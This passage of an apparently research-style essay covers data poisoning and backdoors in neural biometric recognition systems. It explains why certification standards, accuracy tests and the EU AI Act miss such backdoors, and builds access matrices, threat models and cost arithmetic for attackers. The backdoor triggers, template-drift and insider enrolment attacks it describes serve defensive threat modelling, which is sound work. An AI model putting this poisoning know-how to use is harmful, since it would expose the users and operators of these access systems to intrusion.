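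The ten factors come from a 2009 standard. Its new edition, ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025), has almost the same threat headings, none of which mentions training data. The new edition also leaves out requirements on databases, which it treats as non-biometric. ISO/IEC 19989-1 considers altered biometric data only as a way to mount other attacks and does not cover evaluation of the measures that protect the data.

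Stored templates have their own standard, ISO/IEC 24745, which covers the confidentiality and integrity of biometric data in storage and transfer, and the secure link between a template and an identity. ERNW's researchers broke that link in Windows Hello by swapping two users' account identifiers.

Enrolment has had more attention. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) covers blended photographs, and CEN's draft includes tests in which somebody enrols another person's features or a morph. ISO/IEC has also been working on *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which covers attackers who feed data into the system without using its sensor.

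ISO/IEC 19989-1 adds only recognition accuracy and the detection of fakes to existing evaluation criteria. Its stated reason is that those criteria can already evaluate the properties biometric products share with other IT products. This makes sense for a database but works less well for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on training data that the finished product doesn't contain.

The working group responsible for the general criteria has recognised part of this problem. In ISO/IEC's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025), it lists AI among the technologies that might not fit the current concept of a product under evaluation. It also reports two proposals, one to extend the general criteria to AI and one to rate attacks on AI by the effort they require. ISO/IEC's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a planned standard for image recognition, including faces,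 takes the second approach. All three parts of ISO/IEC 19989 are also under revision, so a later edition could cover training data.

### What does an evaluator see?

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate IT products against published requirements. Its module for biometric unlocking comes from BIO-iTC, a group of companies, government agencies, test laboratories and academics. According to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security*, the group published version 2.0 of the module in March 2025. It published a draft of version 2.1 in January 2026.

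The draft adds two threats to those in the general requirements for mobile devices. In one, an attacker tries his own face or finger. In the other, he follows public instructions to make a fake. This second threat applies only if the vendor claims to protect against it. BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026) explains that the changes in version 2.1 concern stricter testing with fakes.

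The module does protect enrolment and templates. Users have to enter a PIN, a password or similar before they can enrol, and the device must not store or send out unencrypted biometric data. These rules would stop a stranger from adding his face to a phone he has picked up, but they wouldn't stop the phone's owner from enrolling with a patch on her face, because the module assumes she enrols correctly.

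Evaluators see little of how the network was developed. Under BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021), the guide to version 1.1 of the module, they rely solely on the developer's report for error rates, so they don't need to recruit large numbers of test subjects. BIO-iTC gives two reasons: under the module's assumptions, nobody uses the biometric feature for sensitive services such as banking, and the device limits the number of failed attempts.

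The developer's report has to describe the people tested, the procedure, the settings and the results, but not the source of the training data or of the starting weights. Evaluators test the product with fakes "in a black-box manner", as BIO-iTC puts it, and should finish within a week. For some other tests, the developer has to provide a special version of the product that outputs internal data such as quality scores. A certification scheme can therefore require access to a product's internals, but quality scores don't show whether the weights were poisoned.

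The same guide includes a test for templates that change during use. The evaluator presents samples until the product creates a new template, then checks that the product used only samples of sufficient quality. The attacker in coloured glasses described by Lovisotto and colleagues could pass this check if his pictures were sharp and well lit. Version 2.0 has replaced this guide, so current evaluations may differ in detail.

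The second part of ISO/IEC 19989 (ISO/IEC, 2020) is more demanding about accuracy. It has evaluators repeat some of the developer's tests and run independent ones. This makes it harder for a vendor to misreport its error rates, but the tests still measure how the finished product behaves.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

BIO-iTC's draft limits false matches to 1 in 10,000, and the developer has to show this with at least 80 per cent confidence. A system that was exactly at the limit would get through n comparisons without a false match with probability

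0.9999ⁿ

This falls to 20 per cent at about 16,100 comparisons. Comparing 180 people with one another gives 16,110 pairs, so 180 people with no false matches would be enough if the pairs were independent.

Now suppose the network contains the sticky-note backdoor. Nobody in the test has a note on their face, so the product passes. Even if one person in 1,000 wore something that activated the backdoor, the chance of finding two such people among the 180 would be about 1.4 per cent. The product could also pass a bigger test, because 300 people make 44,850 pairs and a single false match would still leave it within the limit.

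Testing more subjects gives a better estimate of ordinary errors, but it doesn't reveal poisoning if the trigger never appears. In the Master Key attack, for example, the trigger is one man's face. An evaluator who knew the trigger could check for it in minutes, but without that knowledge would have to search through countless patterns, colours, accessories and positions.

NIST's face recognition evaluations have the same limitation despite their much larger scale. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST measures its errors on images the developers haven't seen. The results are strong evidence of accuracy in ordinary use, and they could expose a backdoor that reduced that accuracy. But NIST has no clean copy of the network for comparison, and a backdoor may not reduce accuracy. For example, Le Roux and colleagues' poisoned GhostFaceNet rejected fewer genuine pairs than the clean version.

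### Networks that change after certification

In CEN's working draft of March 2024, a separate clause on machine learning requires the training data to differ from the test data. This prevents a vendor from getting a good score on pictures the network has already seen, but a poisoned training set can meet the requirement as easily as a clean one.

The draft adds no further requirement if the network stays fixed, and treats the results as valid for the product's whole life, but it requires a new evaluation if the vendor retrains the network. It tolerates some loss of accuracy, and in its example the share of genuine attempts rejected may rise from 3 to 80 per cent. The example must contain a misprint, because the stated limit is half an order of magnitude, or roughly a tripling, which would give about 9.5 per cent. Even a tripling is a loose limit, since poisoning raised MobileFaceNet's false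 rejections by only about a third.

For products that learn continuously, the draft sets a schedule of repeated tests. The first comes after a period chosen by the manufacturer, or four days by default. If the results are at least as good as before, the interval doubles. Otherwise it halves, though never to less than 24 hours.

This rule would benefit an attacker whose backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, because five good results in a row would lengthen the interval from four days to 128. The schedule is better suited to catching a product whose accuracy has gradually declined. The later final draft, CEN's *Requirements for biometric products* (2026), keeps the clause on machine learning, but the details may have changed.

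### The EU AI Act

*Machine Learning 102* (Schorn, 2023) noted that Article 15 of the proposed AI Act named data poisoning, and the text adopted in 2024 still does. The article requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, vendors must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or of pre-trained components.

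Article 15 covers both the poisoned pictures and the poisoned public models that could enter a vendor's pipeline. But it doesn't prescribe a test, and "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much a vendor must do. It is also unclear how far the duty covers attacks by a vendor's own engineer, who may be neither unauthorised nor a third party.

The Act lists three kinds of high-risk biometric system: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A watchlist camera at an airport would normally qualify, so Article 15 would apply to one that used the network Zehavi and colleagues edited to hide chosen people.

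The list excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that confirm who somebody is solely to unlock a device, provide a service or admit them to premises. The stated reason is that they are likely to have only a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's data without their involvement. This distinction is reasonable for privacy, but it is a poor guide to the damage a backdoor could do, because that depends on what the system protects, such as an office or a nuclear plant.

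For systems the Act covers, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An airport that buys a watchlist system is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are suitable, but it doesn't have to audit the vendor's training set. It takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

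A provider that buys a component, such as a trained network, must have a written agreement with the supplier that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply. This rule doesn't apply to most components released under a free and open-source licence. A provider that builds on such a model is still responsible for the finished system, but can't rely on the model's maker for help.

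The Act can give an outside assessor much deeper access than the biometric certification schemes do. When an approved body assesses a system, it may examine the training data where relevant. If other means are not enough, it can also request access to the trained model and its parameters. Even with this access, finding clean-label poison among millions of pictures would be difficult.

Whether this assessment takes place depends partly on technical standards. A provider of remote identification that fully applies the relevant EU-recognised standards may choose to assess itself. If those standards don't exist, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use an outside assessor. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Once the EU recognises the full set, vendors will have clearer guidance on poisoning, but fewer of them may have to show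 their training data to an outside assessor.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A private operator could therefore keep using an older network that contains a backdoor, and Article 15 might never require the vendor to look for it.

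## What should a threat model for a deployed biometric system say?

An employer can't learn from a certificate or the AI Act who could poison its door system, so it has to work that out itself. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* calls for threat models based on realistic deployment conditions instead of laboratory assumptions. A practical way to write one is to list everyone with any access to the system and everything they might alter, then look for evidence about each combination.

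Parts of such a list already exist. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019) describes a well-known set of attack points in a biometric system and marks two of them, classifier training and the template update rule, as targets for poisoning. *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model* (2011) matches attack points with the parties inside a system that could use them. The matrix below also covers the people who supply data and models.

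### An access matrix

The entries describe a typical system in which a vendor trains the network in advance and an operator, such as an employer, runs it at its own site. An outside user is anyone who isn't enrolled.

| | Training samples | Labels | Weights | Enrolment | Stored templates | Updates | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Public pictures that the vendor copies | Names attached to those pictures | No known route | Only by posing as a new user | Through a software flaw | Only if accepted as somebody else | Yes, for a limited number of attempts |
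| Enrolled insider | Own samples, if the vendor collects them | Own account name | No known route | Own | Through a software flaw | Own | Yes |
| Operator's administrator | Users' samples, if the vendor collects them | Users' names at this site | The local copy, if there is one | Anyone's at this site | Anyone's at this site | Anyone's at this site | Yes, including the device itself |
| Data supplier | Whatever it supplies | Whatever it supplies | No direct route | No | No | No | Only as a visitor |
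| Model supplier | Data for the starting model | Labels for the starting model | The starting model | No | No | No | Only as a visitor |
| Vendor's employee | Depends on permissions | Depends on permissions | Depends on permissions | Only with remote access | If the vendor hosts them | Can change the rule in a new version | Only as a visitor |

An attack usually needs several cells, often from different rows. For example, the data supplier who plants a trigger is rarely the person who later uses it at the sensor, so the threat model should also state how many people have to cooperate.

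### Evidence for each cell

An operator should treat these entries as a first draft and replace them with what it knows about its own product. Each entry should specify what the attacker can do, how much they can alter, and what evidence supports these claims.

Research papers often leave out details about the attacker that a buyer needs. *From Detection to Correction*, for example, assumes that a skilful attacker "gains write access to the training data pipeline". That is enough for testing a defence, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the attacker is a data supplier or an employee, how he got in, or how many samples he can change.

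The next table shows how much a bare answer can hide.

| Cell | Bare answer | Entry with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, stored templates, Windows PC | Yes | Can decrypt, swap or replace templates on that PC, according to Insinuator; a hardened sign-in mode protects PCs that support it |
| Enrolled insider, training samples, Rekognition | Yes | Can contribute his own photographs unless the customer opts out; Amazon's terms allow this but don't specify how many pictures it uses |
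| Enrolled insider, training samples, Azure Face | No | Microsoft promises not to train on customers' pictures; customers have to trust it |
| Vendor's employee, labels, most products | Probably | Somebody must be able to correct labels; vendors rarely publish who, or who checks the changes |

A test on the product is the best evidence, though it may apply only to one version. A vendor's technical guide is weaker evidence. A contractual promise establishes only what the vendor is allowed to do, which can differ from what its staff are able to do. If nobody has checked, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "no".

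Grosse and colleagues point out that research often treats access as either present or absent, while in practice it comes in levels. It also matters whether someone can read data or change them. In *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers*, Bienstock, Escudero and colleagues (2026) describe a JPMorganChase design for searching very large databases, for instance to approve payments by face. They clearly state that they trust the scanners, because these would have liveness checks and tamper protection, and that they assume an attacker may get into the central database. The database therefore stores cryptographic hashes computed from each template, which reveal almost nothing about the face.

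Hashing protects Ana's privacy if an intruder can only read the database. Hashing alone wouldn't stop an intruder who can also write to the database and knows how the system works, because he could compute the hashes for his own face and store them under her name. A threat model that only records whether an attacker has access to stored templates would not distinguish between these two intruders.

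### A phone that updates its templates

Suppose Ana unlocks her phone with her face. The maker trained the networks on its own scans and never receives users' pictures. Like Face ID, the phone temporarily adds new samples to her template after a successful unlock, or after a close but failed match followed by the passcode.

| Poisoning route | Access still needed to exploit it | Who can prevent it |
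|---|---|---|
| Disguised samples that make the template drift | The phone on several occasions, and a disguise that passes as Ana at least once | The maker, through its update rule |
| A similar face, added with the passcode | The phone and the passcode | Ana, by keeping the passcode secret; the maker, by limiting such updates |
| A backdoor in the antispoofer | The phone, the trigger and a convincing likeness of Ana | The maker, by checking its data and models |
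| An all-to-one backdoor in the feature extractor | The phone, the trigger, and Ana's own enrolment with the trigger on her face | The maker; in practice also Ana, who has no reason to enrol that way |

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in a million. After five failed matches, the phone requires the passcode. A thief who tries his own face therefore has at most about a 5 in a million chance of getting in. An attack that worked on one phone in 1,000 would be at least 200 times as likely to succeed, so a success rate that looks low in a paper could still matter.

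The five-attempt limit makes template drift harder, because the attacker would have few chances to experiment on the victim's phone. He would also need to return to the phone before his earlier samples expire.

Of the attacks through training, a backdoor in the antispoofer deserves the most attention, because a gang could use it on every stolen phone of the same model. On a phone that measures depth, though, the matcher would still reject a flat photograph of the owner. Ana can't inspect the antispoofer, but she can turn off face unlocking if she is worried about it.

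### An office door with uploaded photographs

Now suppose Ana's employer buys a door system with a finished model. Employees upload their own photographs through an app, and nobody checks them. The templates are on a server in the office and don't change during use.

| Poisoning route | Access still needed to exploit it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe uploads a picture with a patch, or one that blends her face with Dan's | Dan at the door, with or without a patch depending on the method | The employer, by supervising enrolment |
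| An administrator puts Dan's template under Ana's name | Dan at the door | The employer, by restricting and logging changes; the vendor, by protecting the database |
| An outsider changes the templates through a software flaw | The outsider or a friend at the door | The vendor, by fixing the flaw; the employer, by installing the fix |
| The vendor's model has an all-to-one backdoor | Chloe's enrolment with the trigger, then Dan at the door with the same trigger | The vendor, by checking its data; the employer, by supervising enrolment |
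| Somebody edits the weights to merge Ana and Dan | Photographs of both, access to the model before installation, and Dan at the door | The vendor and whoever delivers the model |

Replacing uploads with a camera isn't enough. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* tested both ways of enrolling on five commercial services, with the attackers wearing printed patches at login. The table shows how many of the 25 insider-attacker pairs succeeded.

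| Service | Insider enrolled with an edited digital picture | Insider enrolled in front of a camera |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 | 24 |
| Face++ | 23 | 24 |
| Alibaba | 15 | 14 |
| Tencent | 6 | 8 |
| Huawei | 4 | 2 |
| All five | 72 | 72 |

The totals are identical, so somebody also has to check that Chloe has nothing on her face when she enrols. The same check would stop an all-to-one backdoor with a visible trigger, even if the employer knew nothing about the vendor's training data.

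The employer should also consider how often people may replace their photographs. In the same paper's survey, 59 of 73 users of face recognition said that a system had failed to recognise them. An employer that receives many such complaints will be tempted to let people upload a new picture whenever they like. Chloe could then enrol properly under supervision and replace the picture a week later.

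### Behavioural authentication retrained on user logs

In the last example, a bank's app checks how customers type and swipe. Every month, the vendor retrains one shared network on 5 million recorded sessions, 100 from each of 50,000 customers. Each session is labeled with the account name.

Several assumptions hold for this system but not for the phone or the door. Ana is in the training data, her name is one of the labels, and ordinary customers supply the samples.

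| Poisoning route | Access still needed to exploit it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers alter their own sessions | Enough accounts, then the trigger and the victim's login details | The vendor, by limiting how much each person contributes |
| Somebody uses Ana's account, and the system records his sessions under her name | Ana's login details or her unlocked phone, then and later | The bank, by requiring another check before it keeps a session for training |
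| A vendor's employee edits the logs | The trigger and the victim's login details | The vendor, by restricting and logging changes |

One dishonest customer supplies only 0.002 per cent of the sessions. Le Roux and colleagues' face backdoor still worked at a poison rate of 0.05 per cent. Here that would mean 2,500 sessions, or 25 accounts, which isn't many for a fraud ring. But the face experiment put all the poisoned pictures under one name, and this attacker would have to spread the sessions over 25 accounts. No good evidence shows whether a behavioural network would learn such a backdoor. In Lahrech and colleagues' tests, the trigger added little to the attacker's chances and sometimes reduced them.

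Without a limit per customer, a single customer with a script might produce all 2,500 sessions. The limit is useless if one person can open many accounts, so the bank's identity checks also protect its training data.

Somebody who takes over Ana's account gets samples of his own behaviour labelled "Ana", which an outsider rarely has. He can already log in as her, but poisoning could still help him if the bank uses behaviour to stop unusual transfers. He might use the account harmlessly for a month, wait for the next round of training, and then try to empty the account.

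This route is easy to miss if a threat model covers only the finished system. *LABBA* (2026), a proposal for behavioural authentication that uses a language model, lists four attacks: imitating behaviour closely enough to reach the threshold, compromising stored templates, injecting synthetic data, and manipulating the trained language model, for example through prompt injection. None of them targets training. If a product with this threat model later retrained on its logs, synthetic sessions that an attacker had injected to get in once could also end up in the training data.

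### When is training access worth its cost?

According to Grosse and colleagues, attackers attack only if the benefits outweigh the costs. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) rates attacks on biometric sensors by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment they require. The same factors are useful for comparing a bad template with a bad model.

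Chloe and a data supplier differ most in opportunity. Chloe can choose the day she enrols, and a printed patch is cheap. A data supplier has to plant his pictures before training, perhaps years before anybody knows which offices will buy the product.

| | Bad template | Backdoor that needs an accomplice | Backdoor that needs no accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider needed | An enrolled user or administrator | Somebody who can reach the training data, and an enrolled user at each site | Somebody who can reach the training data or weights |
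| Scale | One account | One account for each accomplice | Potentially every customer |
| Persistence | Until somebody replaces the template | Until somebody replaces the model or the accomplice's template | Until the vendor replaces the model everywhere |
| Chance of detection | An odd picture or template may attract attention | Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it, but the enrolment picture may look odd | Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it |
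| Best evidence | Physical tests on commercial products | A small physical test on a research system | Digital tests on particular designs |

An attacker who has an accomplice can use FIBA instead of a backdoor. Corrupting a vendor's data to get a less conspicuous or more reliable trigger is probably not worthwhile if the target is a single office door.

A backdoor that needs no accomplice can pay for itself through scale. Let C be the one-off cost of corrupting the model, a the cost of an enrolment attack at one site, and b the cost of using the backdoor at one site. For N sites, the backdoor is cheaper if C + Nb < Na, which means

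N > C / (a − b)

Suppose it costs $500,000 to bribe somebody at the vendor, $12,000 per office to attack through enrolment, including a bribe for an employee, and $2,000 per office to use the backdoor. The two attacks cost the same at 50 offices, and the backdoor is cheaper above that number. If the backdoor also requires an accomplice in each office, using it costs at least $12,000 per office, and it never becomes cheaper than attacking through enrolment.

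Every time the attacker uses the backdoor, he risks exposing it. If the risk is 2 per cent each time, he can expect about 50 uses before somebody discovers it. If the vendor then removed it everywhere, the attacker would on average only just recover his costs. A vendor can therefore deter such attacks by replacing compromised models quickly, even if it can't find the backdoor in advance.

These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. *A Human-Centered Risk Evaluation of Biometric Systems Using Conjoint Analysis* (2024) notes that earlier methods assume the necessary values can be observed or set freely, and that a planned measure's effect on risk is often hard to predict. It proposes using conjoint analysis to estimate in advance how much a measure would reduce attackers' motivation. This survey technique infers what people value from their choices between combinations of features.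 Such surveys could make the guesses more systematic, but respondents may not think like attackers.

Some attackers can't use enrolment at all. A wanted man, for example, doesn't choose which photograph the police put on a watchlist. He could wear a disguise every time he passes a camera, or look for somebody able to edit the model. Zehavi and colleagues' method of hiding a chosen person would help him more than any number of bad templates.

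### Why keep the powerful attacker?

Few people can access a vendor's training data or weights. That is a good reason to rate attacks on training as unlikely, but their consequences could still be large.

Suppose a vendor has 5,000 customers. In a given year, each customer has a 1 in 100 chance of an attack through enrolment, and the vendor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of shipping a backdoor that works at every customer without an accomplice. On average, enrolment attacks affect 50 customers a year and the backdoor affects 0.5. For any one office, enrolment is 100 times the risk, so the employer should spend its money there first.

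For the vendor, half a customer a year is an average of many years in which nothing happens and one in which all 5,000 doors become vulnerable together. If those doors include some at hospitals and power stations, a government may care more about that one year than about the average. The vendor therefore can't reasonably leave the powerful attacker out of its threat model, although an employer could.

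Tekampe and colleagues make a similar point about fakes. A system that recognises 99 per cent of them may still be insecure, because an attacker needs only one "golden fake" that works every time. They also give a formula for combining ordinary false acceptances with successful attacks:

weighted rate = ω × attack success rate + (1 − ω) × false acceptance rate

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, represents how common or harmful attacks are compared with ordinary impostors. A supervised airport gate will probably see fewer fakes than an unattended portable device, so the same product may need different weights in different places.

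The formula for fakes also works for backdoors. Suppose a system has a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent and a backdoor that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If one illegitimate attempt in 1,000 uses the backdoor, the weighted rate is about 0.03 per cent, which few people would notice. If the operator considers the backdoor as important as all ordinary impostors together, the backdoor's weight, ω, is 0.5 and the rate is about 10 per cent. The threat model should state which weight the operator chose and why.

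### What should a poisoning study report?

A study can help with these decisions only if readers can match its attacker to cells in the matrix. To do that, they need the number of poisoned samples as well as the share. The voice survey describes an attack in which half of a victim's enrolment recordings came from the attacker. The experiment used ten recordings, so the attacker supplied five, which is more than the one to three that real systems usually collect in total.

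Studies should also report who controls the labels and how many of the enrolled people appear in the training data. The survey criticises another voice study for assuming that the attacker can add samples under the victim's name. Researchers can avoid this assumption by removing the test users from the training set, and they can report how many they removed.

Cleaning can remove most of an attacker's poisoned samples before the network trains on them, so researchers should put their samples through a realistic cleaning process and report how many survive. People may notice some of the survivors. Iwamatsu and colleagues tried two other ways of hiding a spoof in pictures of live faces, and thought an administrator might notice the results because they looked so unnatural.

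Attacks should also be tested against the whole system, not just one network. *A Comprehensive Risk Analysis Method for Adversarial Attacks on Biometric Authentication Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier work for focusing on isolated components or single types of attack, and instead simulates scenarios that account for how the components depend on one another. If an attack requires an accomplice to enrol, the test should include enrolment as well as login. For physical tests, the threat model should state how many people took part, how far apart the sessions were, and how many attempts each person had.

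Finally, every study should compare its poisoning attack with the same trigger on a clean network, which shows how much the poisoning added, and with an attack that needs no training access, tested on the same system.

Le Roux and colleagues' study of complete face recognition systems does fairly well on this list.

| What to report | Le Roux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Number and share of poisoned samples | Shares only |
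| Control over labels | Tested with and without it |
| Overlap between training and enrolled people | No check described |
| Cleaning | A defence during training, but no cleaning beforehand |
| Full-pipeline success | Yes, in 20 pipelines, for a single pass through the system |
| Physical tests | Ten people over two days, with much lower success between days |
| Attack without training access | Yes, FIBA, which did about as well as a small-patch backdoor |

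The main gaps concern the data. The researchers took 4,096 pictures of 256 people from CelebA-Spoof for the pipeline tests, and they also trained their antispoofers on data from CelebA-Spoof. They don't say whether the training data excluded these 256 people. If it included them, the antispoofers may have handled their faces better than they would handle new ones.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used simple antispoofers because the industry keeps its best data and methods private, and they call for more physical tests. They also poisoned only one network at a time. An attacker might do better by planting the same trigger in two networks, but would have to compromise two suppliers if the networks came from different companies.

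An employer would still need a follow-up study to judge the risk of a sticky-note attack at its office door. The study would need to measure how many of the poisoned pictures get through a vendor's data cleaning and how often the note works several weeks after the accomplice enrols.
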